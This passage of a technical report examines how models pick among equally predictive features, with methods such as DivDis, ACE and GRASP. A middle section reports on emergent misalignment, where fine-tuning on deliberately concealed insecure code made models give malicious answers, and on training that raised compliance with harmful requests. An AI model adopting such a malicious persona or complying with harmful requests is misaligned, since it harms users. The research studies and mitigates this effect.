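People sometimes want to change an outcome as well as predict it. Moonlight can be used to predict the tide, but shading a harbour from the moon won't prevent flooding. This is not a counterexample to the objection, because acting on one feature while leaving the other alone separates them. But it limits the objection to features that neither accident nor deliberate action can separate. Even when features can't be separated, some people care which one a model uses. If a club admits all men and no women, an employer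 who hires only club members chooses the same people as one who hires only men, but one might still want to know which rule the employer is following.

### What each account needs to know

On the causal account, we need to know what the labellers responded to. If they could have responded to several features, we also need to know what they would have written had those features pointed to different labels. On the intent account, we need to know what answer the designer wants on conflict inputs, which the designer may never have considered. Eisenstein's conclusion that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the subject applies to both accounts.

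Perfectly correlated training data cannot show which feature the labellers used or which one the designer wanted the model to use. If the face and the word in the pictures are perfectly correlated, labellers who go by the face write the same labels as labellers who go by the word. The designer's wishes have even less connection to the data, because they affect it only if they influence the choice of pictures or the labelling.

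A labelled conflict input can therefore show which feature the labellers use without showing which one the designer wants. If the emotion project's labellers see a smiling face marked SAD and write "happy", that is good evidence that they go by the face. The designer of the text extractor, who is reusing their labels, still wants "sad". Labels on conflict inputs show what a designer wants only if the labellers are following that designer's instructions, and one has to learn that from the instructions or from the designer.

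## Which feature a model learns, and why its choice is not evidence

A classifier trained only on the labelled part of HappyFaces still returns an answer for a smiling face marked SAD. The learner's inductive bias determines that answer, because the labels do not. This bias includes the network's design, the training procedure and any earlier training on other data.

Every learner needs such a bias. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, credit this point to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who argued for it in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Mitchell defined bias as any basis for choosing among generalisations other than their consistency with the training examples. Suppose a learner without bias keeps every rule that fits the labels and predicts by majority vote. The four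 rules from earlier would split two to two on the smiling face marked SAD, and counting more features would not break the tie. An unbiased learner could only repeat the labels it had seen.

In a toy problem from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where each shape had its own location. The network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the experimenters controlled for it. Most people would have used shape, which fits the training pictures just as well, so the network's preference for location came from its inductive bias.

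### Experiments with equally predictive features

When researchers say that a network "prefers" or "chooses" a feature, they are describing how often its answers on conflict inputs agree with that feature. For a fair comparison, they first make the features equally predictive. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* with pictures of simple symbols in three categories. In the training set, colour, size, shape and orientation all matched the category, so any one of them was enough to identify it. The test set contained every combination equally often, and the team scored each network once as a colour classifier, once as a shape classifier and so on. A network that followed only colour would score 100 per cent on colour and 33.3 per cent on each of the others, because each feature has three values and any two features match in a third of the test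 images.

The team trained three kinds of network, ten times each from different random starting weights. All three kinds relied mainly on colour, scoring near 100 per cent on it. Two of them scored 33.3 per cent on every other feature, and the third made some use of size, shape and orientation. On photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age all matched the label, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then on gender, then on age. These three features together did not account for the networks' perfect scores on faces like those in training, so the networks probably also used a feature that nobody had annotated.

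The thirty training runs all learn to use colour because they share a bias. Scimeca and colleagues explain this bias by descriptional complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a feature. Networks that use a simple feature take up a much larger share of the possible weight settings, so training is more likely to reach one.

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, varied the difficulty of the features. They stacked two pictures on top of each other, with both halves perfectly correlated with the label, and called the bottom half the core feature and the top half the spurious one. They measured difficulty by how many layers of a network a picture passes through, on average, before the network's answer settles. After training, they blanked out the top half and recorded how often the network was still right:

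| Top half ("spurious") | Bottom half ("core") | Easier half | Accuracy from the bottom half alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aeroplane or car** | Coat or dress | Bottom | 98.95% |
| **Digit 0 or 1** | Coat or dress | Top | 50.75% |
| **Aeroplane or car** | One of two Japanese characters | Bottom | 98.30% |
| **Digit 0 or 1** | One of two Japanese characters | Top | 50.48% |
| **Aeroplane or car** | Digit 0 or 1 | Bottom | 99.5% |
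| **Japanese characters, one marked with a white patch** | Digit 0 or 1 | Top | 68.78% |

The first two rows use the same coats and dresses. The network used them when the other half showed vehicles and ignored them when it showed digits. Its accuracy on new pictures from the training source was at least 98.9 per cent in all six cases, so that measure did not reveal the difference. The last row averages four runs that differed widely, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

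How easy a feature is to learn also depends on the network. Murali and colleagues describe images of digits with a white patch at the bottom left if the digit is even and at the bottom right if it is odd. A network that ignores where things are in the image cannot use the patch's position, so it learns the digits, while a network that is sensitive to position learns the patch. Treating the learned feature as the intended one would therefore give different answers for the two networks.

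A model's reliance on a feature also does not prove that the feature is simpler. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) proves that a linear classifier can learn to rely on an incidental feature that predicts the label only most of the time, even when the intended feature is just as simple and always predicts the label. The paper traces this to imbalances that the correlation creates in the data.

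### Language models and large vision models

Pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large and varied collection of data, can change which feature the model relies on. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on film reviews in which the sentiment and the presence of the word "film" always went together. On conflict reviews, where the two features pointed to different labels, its answers matched the sentiment only 19.7 per cent of the time, so it mostly followed the word. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), Si, Friedman and colleagues ran a similar test on two versions of GPT-3, an early large language model. They put 16 labelled reviews in the prompt, chosen so that sentiment and some other feature, such as the review's length or the word "food", fitted the labels equally well. On 1,200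 conflict reviews, both versions strongly favoured sentiment.

Even the two versions of GPT-3 differed on other tasks. When the examples were pairs of sentences, the label could depend either on whether one sentence implied the other or on how many words they shared. The basic version tended to use the shared words, while the version that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions used the implication. Si and colleagues point out that a user could have intended either feature. A strong preference can also outweigh evidence. The instruction-trained model kept labeling by sentiment even when the prompt contained counterexamples showing that the labels followed punctuation.

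Dasgupta and colleagues' film reviews also provide a test of the "either" rule from earlier, which still fits when counterexamples come from only one cell. In a second training set, "film" appeared in half the reviews of one sentiment and in none of the other. Reviews of the first sentiment without the word showed that the label did not simply follow the word. The network trained on this set correctly classified only 30.1 per cent of reviews that combined "film" with the other sentiment, compared with 84 per cent for a network that had never seen the word in training. The extra reviews fitted both the sentiment rule and the rule in which either feature is enough, and the network's answers were closer to the second.

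In vision-language models, a small change in wording can affect which feature a model uses. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and a Claude model, all of which newer models have since replaced. In one task, the model learned that a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", and then had to name a yellow cube. On average, the models leaned moderately towards shape, and more so with photographs than with descriptions. In the descriptions, changing "an object that has color red and shape cube" to "an object that has shape cube and color red" pushed the models towards shape, although the objects and labels stayed the same. Allen and colleagues suggest that the order may act as a hint, because people tend to mention what matters first. Such a hint would be real information,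 but it comes from the wording and would disappear if the adjectives were shuffled.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that when an object has the shape of one category and the texture of another, ordinary image networks mostly follow texture, whereas networks trained with guidance from language tend to follow shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) argues that an apparent preference for one feature in such tests may only mean that the network failed to recognise the other in the artificially altered picture.

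Fine-tuning, which continues a pretrained model's training on a smaller dataset, raises the same problem for behaviour. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three language models towards one trait at a time and measured how 23 other traits changed. Training the models to be cooperative, for instance, made all three more willing to comply with harmful requests. Examples of cooperation presumably fit "help people work together" and "do as you are told" about equally well.

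The side effects depended on the training method. When Hunter and colleagues had models imitate example answers, the pattern of side effects in one model correlated at 0.71 with the pattern in the others. The patterns from imitation and from a method that rewarded answers for showing the trait correlated at only 0.42. Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts of the side effects of imitation, based on descriptions of the traits, correlated with the results at about 0.35. The team ran each combination only once, so some of the disagreement is noise.

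### From simplicity to intention

People draw two opposite inferences from results like these. Many who work on shortcuts assume that a network learns the easy feature and ignores the one that matters. Methods such as Just Train Twice and EIIL build on this assumption. Others apply Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, and conclude that the learned feature is probably the right one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a hope of this kind about language models that learn from human feedback. The feedback contains errors, but it might be close enough to human values that the simplest rule fitting it is the behaviour the developers intended.

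Neither inference works in general, because the two designers who share the HappyFaces pictures would get the same classifier while intending different features. If that classifier follows the word, the shortcut view implies that the face is the intended feature, which is wrong for the text extractor, and the Occam view implies that the word is, which is wrong for the emotion recogniser.

The network's choice does reveal which feature is easier for that network. To get from there to the designer's intention, we need a premise about how often the intended feature is the easier one. Let $a$ be the share of similar tasks in which it is, and suppose that before training the face and the word seem equally likely to be intended, and equally likely to be the easier one. If the network then follows the word, the odds are

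$$\frac{P(\text{word intended})}{P(\text{face intended})} = \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The word is probably the intended feature if $a = 0.9$, and the face probably is if $a = 0.2$. If $a = 0.5$, the network's choice is not evidence for either. Murali and colleagues built their six datasets so that the core half was easier in three of them, which gives $a = 0.5$. Estimating $a$ for real tasks requires a collection of tasks whose intended features we already know.

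Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a formula for when a simplicity-seeking learner changes rules. In their idealised account, the learner picks the rule $p$ that gives the shortest total description of the model and the data:

$$\hat{p}_N = \arg\min_{p}\Big[\,L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*_x \,\|\, p_x)\Big]$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of examples, and the last factor is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each label with the rule instead of the true process $p^*$. Suppose the word rule takes 20 bits to describe and the face rule takes 200. If the labels follow the face and 5 per cent of the pictures are exceptions to the word rule, the word rule needs about 0.29 extra bits per picture, so the face rule has the smaller total after about 630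 pictures. With perfect correlation neither rule needs extra bits, so the second term is zero for any $N$ and the word rule's total stays 180 bits smaller.

Marty and colleagues call simplicity bias a "double-edged sword" because it can favour an incidental feature or protect against one. They tested handwritten digits with an incidental colour, which is simpler than the digit's shape, and an incidental watermark, which is harder to learn because there are many patterns to memorise. According to their theory, a learner given more data first switches from colour to shape and can eventually switch from shape to the watermark. Whether the simpler feature is the intended one therefore depends on which incidental features are present. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found a similar dependence in large image models. Models with a stronger simplicity bias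 did better on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, but more complex models better resisted pictures altered to fool them.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the original form of this problem in 1955. Every emerald that anyone has seen is green, so people expect the next one to be green. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) gives roughly this definition of his word *grue*: a thing is grue if it is green when observed before some future time $t$ and blue when observed after. All the emeralds seen so far are grue as well as green, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are grue" just as well, but that hypothesis predicts that emeralds observed after $t$ will be blue.

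In this report's terms, "green" and "grue" are perfectly correlated features, the observations before $t$ are the training set, and anything observed after $t$ is a conflict input.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes Goodman's argument that "simple" and "complicated" depend on the language. To us, "green" seems simpler than "grue" because the definition of "grue" mentions a time. But let "bleen" mean blue before $t$ and green after. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the complicated definition for "green": grue before $t$ and bleen after. The same applies to the bit counts above. Marty and colleagues note that $L$ depends on the learner, since a learning algorithm can have any amount of prior knowledge built in.

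Changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program for a rule by at most a fixed amount. This usually matters little in large datasets, because the penalty for a bad fit grows with each example and eventually exceeds any fixed amount. But when two rules both fit the data perfectly, neither accumulates a penalty, so the choice of language can determine which rule is preferred, however large the dataset is.

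Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*. He argued that we should extend "green" to new cases because people have used it in many successful predictions and have never used "grue". *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) calls this conclusion somewhat pessimistic, since the habit might be a historical accident. It also considers an evolutionary account, in which people notice greenness because recognising green things helped their ancestors survive. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, argues that a solution must both rule out "grue" and explain why scientists treat some models as legitimate and reject others that the data support equally well.

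We can't determine entrenchment by examining the emeralds, because it depends on people's past predictions. It can still be a good guide to what a designer meant, since designers have the same habits as other people. Children generalise new names by shape from a very young age, so an adult who teaches a child "dax" with a green cube probably means the shape, and a learner with the same habit will usually guess right.

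### Finding the incidental factor without labels

A pretrained language model has something like entrenchment, because it has learned from a vast amount of text which things usually go together. The strongest objection to the claim that training data alone cannot identify a spurious feature uses this. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions one can find the incidental factor in a fine-tuning dataset without labels for it.

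Their main example is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. Models fine-tuned to write code with security holes also began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues had generated the code by instructing a language model to hide the vulnerabilities as a malicious programmer would. Every example therefore contains a task, $T$ (writing vulnerable code), and a persona, $S$ (someone with bad intentions). Gilligan-Lee and colleagues state that the two are "statistically indistinguishable" in the data, like the face and the word.

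They fine-tune with LoRA, a method that learns a correction matrix $\Delta W$ for each of many places in the network. This matrix is roughly the sum of one contribution $g_i$ from each training example. The theory splits each contribution into a persona part and a task part, $g_i = g_i^S + g_i^T$, and makes three assumptions about them:

| Assumption | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent factor** | $g_i^S = \alpha_i\, u_S v_S^\top$ with $\alpha_i > 0$ and mean $\bar\alpha_S$ | Every example pushes the model towards the persona in the same direction, with varying strength |
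| **Complex task** | $g_i^T = \mu_T + \xi_i$, with $\mu_T$ spread evenly over $r_T$ directions | The task has many parts, such as different kinds of security hole, and none dominates |
| **Spurious means surprising** | $\bar\alpha_S \gg \lVert\mu_T\rVert_F$ and $\bar\alpha_S \gg \tau/\sqrt{N}$ | The push towards the persona is much stronger than the push towards the task, and than the noise |

Here $\tau$ measures how much the task part varies between examples, and $N$ is their number. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with an output direction $u$, an input direction $v$ and a strength, and a standard calculation called singular value decomposition lists them from strongest to weakest. According to the theorem, the strongest pattern in $\Delta W$ nearly coincides with the persona. Let $R$ be the strength of the push towards the persona divided by the strength of the push towards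 the task. Then

$$\text{overlap} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2}{R\sqrt{r_T}} - \text{noise}$$

The overlap is the match between the output directions times the match between the input directions, and it is 1 when both are exact. The persona's contributions all add up in one direction, giving a pattern of strength about $N\bar\alpha_S$, while the task's are spread over many directions. If the push towards the persona is strong enough, the strongest pattern must therefore overlap heavily with the persona. Ignoring noise, the overlap is at least 0.9 when the push towards the persona is five times as strong as the push towards the task and the task covers 16 directions. If the push towards the persona is only half as strong as the push towards the task, the bound falls to 0 and guarantees nothing. More examples shrink the noise term but not the middle term.

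The method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and extracts the strongest pattern, $P_l$, at each place $l$. It then discards that fine-tuned model, starts again from the pretrained one and removes the pattern from every update $g_l$:

$$g_l^{\text{new}} = g_l - c_l P_l$$

Here $c_l$ is how much of the pattern the update contains. The subtraction prevents fine-tuning from strengthening the persona but does not remove what the pretrained model had already learned about it. A second theorem bounds the damage to the task at a fraction of order $1/\sqrt{r_T}$.

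Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on the insecure code with a 32-billion-parameter model, and on two other datasets with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. One of these datasets contained 7,049 conversations with subtly bad medical advice. The other contained 3,407 financial posts from Reddit, of which 70 per cent leaned politically right and the rest were neutral.

| Dataset | Side effect after ordinary fine-tuning | With GRASP | Task score after ordinary fine-tuning | With GRASP |
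|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Insecure code** | 4.0% misaligned answers | 0.0% | 93.9% vulnerable code | 92.3% |
| **Bad medical advice** | 2.7% misaligned answers | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| **Financial posts** | 0.473 probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.397 | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

The result on insecure code is the most impressive. Some misalignment returned after a second pass through the data with a variant that located the persona using labelled examples of aligned and misaligned answers, but not with GRASP. The medical result is harder to judge because the side effect was small to begin with. *Position* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a different model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, produced 5.9 per cent misaligned answers, so 2.7 per cent may not indicate much of a malicious persona. On the financial posts, GRASP removed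 a little over half of the political drift from the starting value of 0.336. But the model scored 1.69 for financial content before any fine-tuning, so both versions of fine-tuning made it worse at the task. This correlation is also only partial, because the neutral posts are counterexamples.

### Where the information comes from

The third assumption brings in information that the fine-tuning data do not contain. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues justify it by splitting the quantity that fine-tuning minimises:

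$$\text{loss} \approx \text{average of } \log\frac{1}{p(T)} \;+\; \text{average of } \log\frac{1}{p(S \mid T)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model assigns. The second term is large when the pretrained model gives the persona a low probability for this task. If a malicious programmer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the term starts at about 13 bits per example. For a persona with a probability of 1 in 4, it starts at only 2 bits. These probabilities come from pretraining, which included plenty of vulnerable code by people who meant no harm and plenty of malicious characters who never wrote code. Those texts are conflict inputs for $T$ and $S$, and the model's weights retain some information from them.

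Several findings support the idea that surprise drives the side effects. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but framed it as teaching material, and the misalignment did not appear. Hunter and colleagues describe inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts explicitly ask for the bad behaviour. This technique reduces emergent misalignment, and its inventors suggest it works because the behaviour is then less surprising. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

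Gilligan-Lee and colleagues call a feature's link with the task spurious when the pretrained model would not have expected it. The teacher in the teaching material accompanied every example, just as the malicious programmer did, and neither was part of the task of writing vulnerable code. They call only the malicious persona's link with the task spurious, because the pretrained model would have expected the teacher's.

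The likelihood proof still holds, since it already covers learners that start from a network trained on other data. Two teams could start with the same pretrained model and the same insecure code, one to generate vulnerable programs for testing security scanners and the other to produce a broadly malicious model for laboratory study. The second goal is realistic, since researchers introduced the medical conversations to produce misaligned models for study. GRASP gives both teams the same model, without the malicious persona that the second team wanted.

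A business could run into the same problem if it wanted a customer-service assistant that always answers in verse and fine-tuned a model on several thousand rhymed replies about refunds, passwords and deliveries. The verse pushes the model in a similar way in every example, the subject matter varies, and no pretrained model would predict that a refund policy rhymes. All three assumptions plausibly hold, so GRASP should identify the verse as spurious and keep the model from learning it, even though the business wants it.

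The reverse error is possible with a factor that is unwanted but unsurprising. A model pretrained on many pictures of ducks would already associate them with water. In Waterbirds-CC the background should therefore produce no unusually strong push, and the theorem does not guarantee finding it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard this outcome as correct because they consider such a link natural, but the designer of a bird classifier would consider it an error.

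The medical test also depends on what the experimenters intended. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues admit that the narrow task and the misalignment cannot be cleanly separated there, because the task is itself to give bad advice. They decided that the models should keep giving bad advice on medical questions but not elsewhere, and scored them accordingly. For practical use, they recommend that someone who knows the subject inspect the strongest patterns and judge whether to remove them. With the rhyming assistant, that person would have to know what the firm had ordered.

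## Information that can settle the question

One correct label on a smiling face marked SAD is enough to choose between the face rule and the word rule. To get that label, somebody has to notice that both rules fit the labelled pictures, find or make a picture on which they disagree, and know the right answer for it. Environment labels can sometimes replace these steps, but not if the correlation is perfect in every environment. Some methods help even then. DivDis and its successors use unlabelled inputs on which the rules disagree to build several classifiers that fit the same labels, and a person then answers a few questions to choose between them. SHIFT lists the features a trained classifier relies on, and a person removes those it should not use.

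### Heads that disagree

Lee and colleagues published DivDis in 2022. It needs the labelled training set and a second, unlabelled set that includes conflict inputs. The model is a single network that ends in several separate output layers, called heads. Each head gives its own answer, so each is a classifier, but the heads share nearly all of the network. The method has five steps:

1. Train every head $f_i$ to reproduce the labels, with the usual penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}$ for wrong answers.
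2. Penalise each pair of heads if their answers on the unlabelled inputs, $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{y}_j$, carry information about each other.
3. Penalise each head if the overall mix of its answers on the unlabelled inputs departs from an expected mix, $p(y)$.
4. Ask a person to label the few unlabelled inputs on which the heads' answers differ most.
5. Keep the head that gets the most of these right.

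Steps 1 to 3 happen together, by minimising a weighted sum:

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i\neq j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i,\hat{y}_j)\,\|\,p(\hat{y}_i)\otimes p(\hat{y}_j)\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

The middle term is the mutual information between two heads. It compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the heads answered independently, and it is zero when one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. A simpler penalty for agreement would not work, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another head would avoid the penalty while using the same feature. The last term is included because a head that always answers "happy" would also have zero mutual information with every other head.

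HappyFaces shows what these penalties favour. If the unlabelled pictures are spread evenly over the four cells, the mutual information between rules that fit the labels is:

| Rules learned by the two heads | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| **Face and face** | 1 bit |
| **Face and "smile and HAPPY"** | 0.31 bits |
| **"Smile and HAPPY" and "smile or HAPPY"** | 0.12 bits |
| **Face and word** | 0 |

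Only the face rule and the word rule reach zero. They also answer "happy" for half the pictures, while the combined rules do so for a quarter or three quarters, which the last term penalises if $p(y)$ is one half. The unlabelled pictures do not rule out the combined rules, because they have no labels to contradict them. DivDis discards those rules because it favours heads that answer independently. This is usually what people want, but if a designer wanted "happy if the face smiles or the word is HAPPY", neither head would be right.

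In Waterbirds-CC, every labelled waterbird is on water and every labelled landbird is on land. DivDis used the original validation set, which has both kinds of bird on both backgrounds, as unlabelled data. With two heads and 16 labels to choose between them, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4 per cent. An ordinary ensemble of two models reached 34.8 per cent, or 36.0 per cent with the same selection step. Selection helps only if one of the candidates is right, and both models in the ordinary ensemble had presumably learned to use the background.

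Lee and colleagues also removed the exceptions from other datasets. They made four versions of the CelebA portraits, each from a different pair of attributes. The table shows two of them, which pair an open mouth with lipstick and attractiveness with smiling. In MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs also known as MNLI, they linked contradictions with words such as "never". Worst-group accuracy, in per cent, was:

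| Method | Waterbirds-CC | CelebA, open mouth | CelebA, attractiveness | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random guessing** | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| **Ordinary training** | 7.0 | 57.0 | 41.1 | 22.8 |
| **Just Train Twice** | 26.5 | 51.2 | 59.8 | 40.5 |
| **GroupDRO** | 47.1 | 59.3 | 61.3 | 39.8 |
| **DivDis** | 82.4 | 85.6 | 68.5 | 71.5 |

The comparison is uneven, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, because the older remedies need labelled exceptions and don't use unlabelled data, but it does confirm that these remedies need such exceptions. In another test, each input paired a handwritten digit with a photograph, with zeros next to cars and ones next to trucks. When the correlation was perfect, ordinary training, Just Train Twice and GroupDRO classified the photographs no better than chance, which was 50 per cent, while DivDis exceeded 75 per cent.

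DivDis has more trouble when several features predict the label. One test combined four small pictures in each input, all perfectly correlated with the label: a digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. With four heads, the best head's accuracy on each was 99.4, 75.1, 66.1 and 53.4 per cent respectively. A model trained directly on the photographs could reach 68.7 per cent, and guessing gives 50. If the photograph were the intended feature, none of the four heads would work well. With two heads, accuracy was lower on all four pictures, most clearly on the house number, where it was 66.5 per cent instead of 75.1.

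The gain was also small on the chest X-rays in which a drain often accompanies a collapsed lung. The measure was the chance that the classifier ranks a random patient with a collapsed lung above a random patient without one. It rose from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737 with DivDis for patients without a drain, and was about 0.90 with both methods for patients with a drain.

### How many questions it takes

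In the test with digits and photographs, one label was enough to choose the better of the two heads when it was for the input on which they differed most. Choosing inputs at random took about 32 labels, because a label can separate the heads only if they disagree on the input, and they may not disagree on a random one. If each head follows its own feature perfectly and the features conflict on half of the unlabelled inputs, five random labels have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one conflict input. If the features conflict on a tenth of the inputs, it takes 29 random labels to reach 95 per cent.

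Lee and colleagues prove a general bound for random labels. To pick the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to label

$$m = \frac{2(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

inputs, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error between the best head and the next best. For two heads whose error rates differ by 50 percentage points, and a 5 per cent risk of choosing wrongly, that is 36 labels. The bound covers noisy labels and imperfect heads, so it is cautious. Adding heads costs little, because $N$ appears only inside a logarithm, but heads that are nearly equally good cost a great deal.

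DivDis with four labels outperformed ordinary training with extra minority examples and deep feature reweighting with a balanced set, both of which had 128 labels. Those methods use each label to adjust a model, while DivDis uses it to choose between models that already exist.

Lee and colleagues also showed that a person can use knowledge of which feature matters, instead of new labels, to choose a head. They applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influence a network's answer, to one training example. One head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph. A person who knows that the photograph matters can pick the right head from that example alone.

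### The share of conflict inputs

DivDis works best when the features are unrelated in the unlabelled set. On HappyFaces, with smiles and frowns equally common and the two kinds of conflict input equally common, the mutual information between the face rule and the word rule depends on the mix rate $r$:

$$I = 1 + r\log_2 r + (1-r)\log_2(1-r)$$

If one head follows the face and the other follows the word, their mutual information is zero at a mix rate of 50 per cent but 0.53 bits at 10 per cent. Two balanced heads can be independent only if they disagree on half of the pictures. If only 10 per cent of the pictures are conflict inputs, where the face and the word disagree, independent heads must also disagree on another 40 per cent, where the face and the word agree. One of the heads must be wrong on each of those pictures, so the penalty for mutual information works against the penalty for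 wrong labels.

D-BAT, the method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), trains classifiers to disagree with one another on unlabelled data. Under perfect correlation, it could learn the intended feature, while earlier methods that used unlabelled data did no better than ordinary training. It works best when the features disagree on every unlabelled input. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that methods of this kind are highly sensitive to the unlabelled data. It describes the data by a *spurious ratio*, the share of inputs on which the unwanted rule gives the right answer. With two rules and two possible answers, this is 1 minus the mix rate.

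HappyFaces tests this sensitivity. Its two targets, set by Aligned AI, are to get both classifiers to score above 90 per cent at the lowest possible mix rate and to get the highest average score over mix rates from 0 to 30 per cent. Aligned AI's own method, then unpublished, scored 92.5 per cent at a mix rate of 10 per cent and averaged 90.3 per cent over the range, compared with 75 per cent for producing the same classifier twice. DivDis did best at a mix rate of around 50 per cent, as the formula suggests.

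A simpler approach is to cluster the unlabelled pictures. An algorithm could sort them into four groups by appearance, match two groups with the labelled pictures and leave the other two for a person to label. Each of those two groups can be "happy" or "sad", which gives the four rules from earlier, so one label per group settles which rule is right. This avoids the assumption that the designer wants a single feature, but it requires the groups to differ by face and word instead of, say, lighting.

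Daniels and colleagues published Aligned AI's approach in 2025 as ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept from the situations in which a system learned it to new ones. ACE also trains several heads, but it asks them to disagree only on the inputs where they already disagree most. With two heads, the penalty on the unlabelled inputs is

$$\mathcal{L}_T = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in \text{Top}(0,1)}\big[\ell(0\mid x_i,\theta_1)+\ell(1\mid x_i,\theta_2)\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in \text{Top}(1,0)}\big[\ell(1\mid x_i,\theta_1)+\ell(0\mid x_i,\theta_2)\big]$$

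Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the heads, and $\ell$ is the penalty for giving too little probability to an answer. $\text{Top}(0,1)$ contains the $k$ inputs for which the first head most strongly predicts 0 and the second predicts 1, and $\text{Top}(1,0)$ contains the $k$ inputs with the opposite pattern. During training, the algorithm repeatedly updates these lists and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on the inputs in them.

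The user has to supply a lower bound on the mix rate, and this bound sets $k$. With 1,000 unlabelled pictures and a bound of 10 per cent, each list has 50 pictures. If the set contains at least 50 smiling faces marked SAD and 50 other faces marked HAPPY, a perfect face classifier and a perfect word classifier have no penalty. Further conflict inputs do not add to the penalty. If the bound is too high, the lists will include ordinary pictures and the right pair of classifiers will have a penalty.

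Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets with perfect correlation, at mix rates from 10 to 100 per cent. ACE with a bound of 10 per cent did best at a mix rate of 10 per cent, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 50 per cent, it beat the other methods at mix rates of 50 per cent and above and did poorly below that. ACE therefore replaces a fixed assumption about the unlabelled data with an adjustable one, and the measured loss is of some use in setting it without labels. The comparison used the test labels to match heads with features, so it measured how well each method produces the candidates, not how well a person chooses among them.

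### One bit about a coin

Before ACE was published in full, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied it to the game in which agents had learned to run to the right-hand end of the level instead of collecting the coin. They first trained a standard agent in the original way, with the coin always at the end. On 50,000 new levels with the coin in random places, this agent collected the coin 59.13 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 55.50 per cent achieved by a program that ignored the coin and only moved or jumped to the right.

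The ACE agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each level. The algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for touching the coin. A person looked at a high-scoring image for each function and chose the coin. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps with the chosen function as its reward, and then collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of the test levels. Unlike the standard agent, it sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed.

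Armstrong and colleagues also tested an agent that maximised the average of the two reward functions without using the person's answer. It collected the coin 65.42 per cent of the time. This compromise is possible in the game because an agent can touch the coin and then run to the end. A classifier cannot compromise on a smiling face marked SAD, because no answer satisfies both the face rule and the word rule.

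The 71.70 per cent is hard to judge by itself because some failures are probably due to monsters and lava rather than the goal. A comparison with an agent that had received real rewards for coins in random places would have shown how many, but the experiment did not include one.

### Classifiers that agree on all available data

Sometimes nobody has any conflict inputs, labelled or not, or nobody knows what they would look like. Suppose that two classifiers, $C_1$ and $C_2$, give the same answer to every input from the available source $D_a$:

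$$C_1(x) = C_2(x) \quad \text{for all } x \sim D_a$$

Suppose two classifiers behave identically on $D_a$, but only one uses the intended feature. Some alignment researchers call the problem of telling them apart *discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers*. In the hard version, a person has only inputs from $D_a$. The relaxed version adds unlabelled conflict inputs, which DivDis and ACE require. Both versions allow inspecting the classifiers' internals and using general data, such as a language model's pretraining text.

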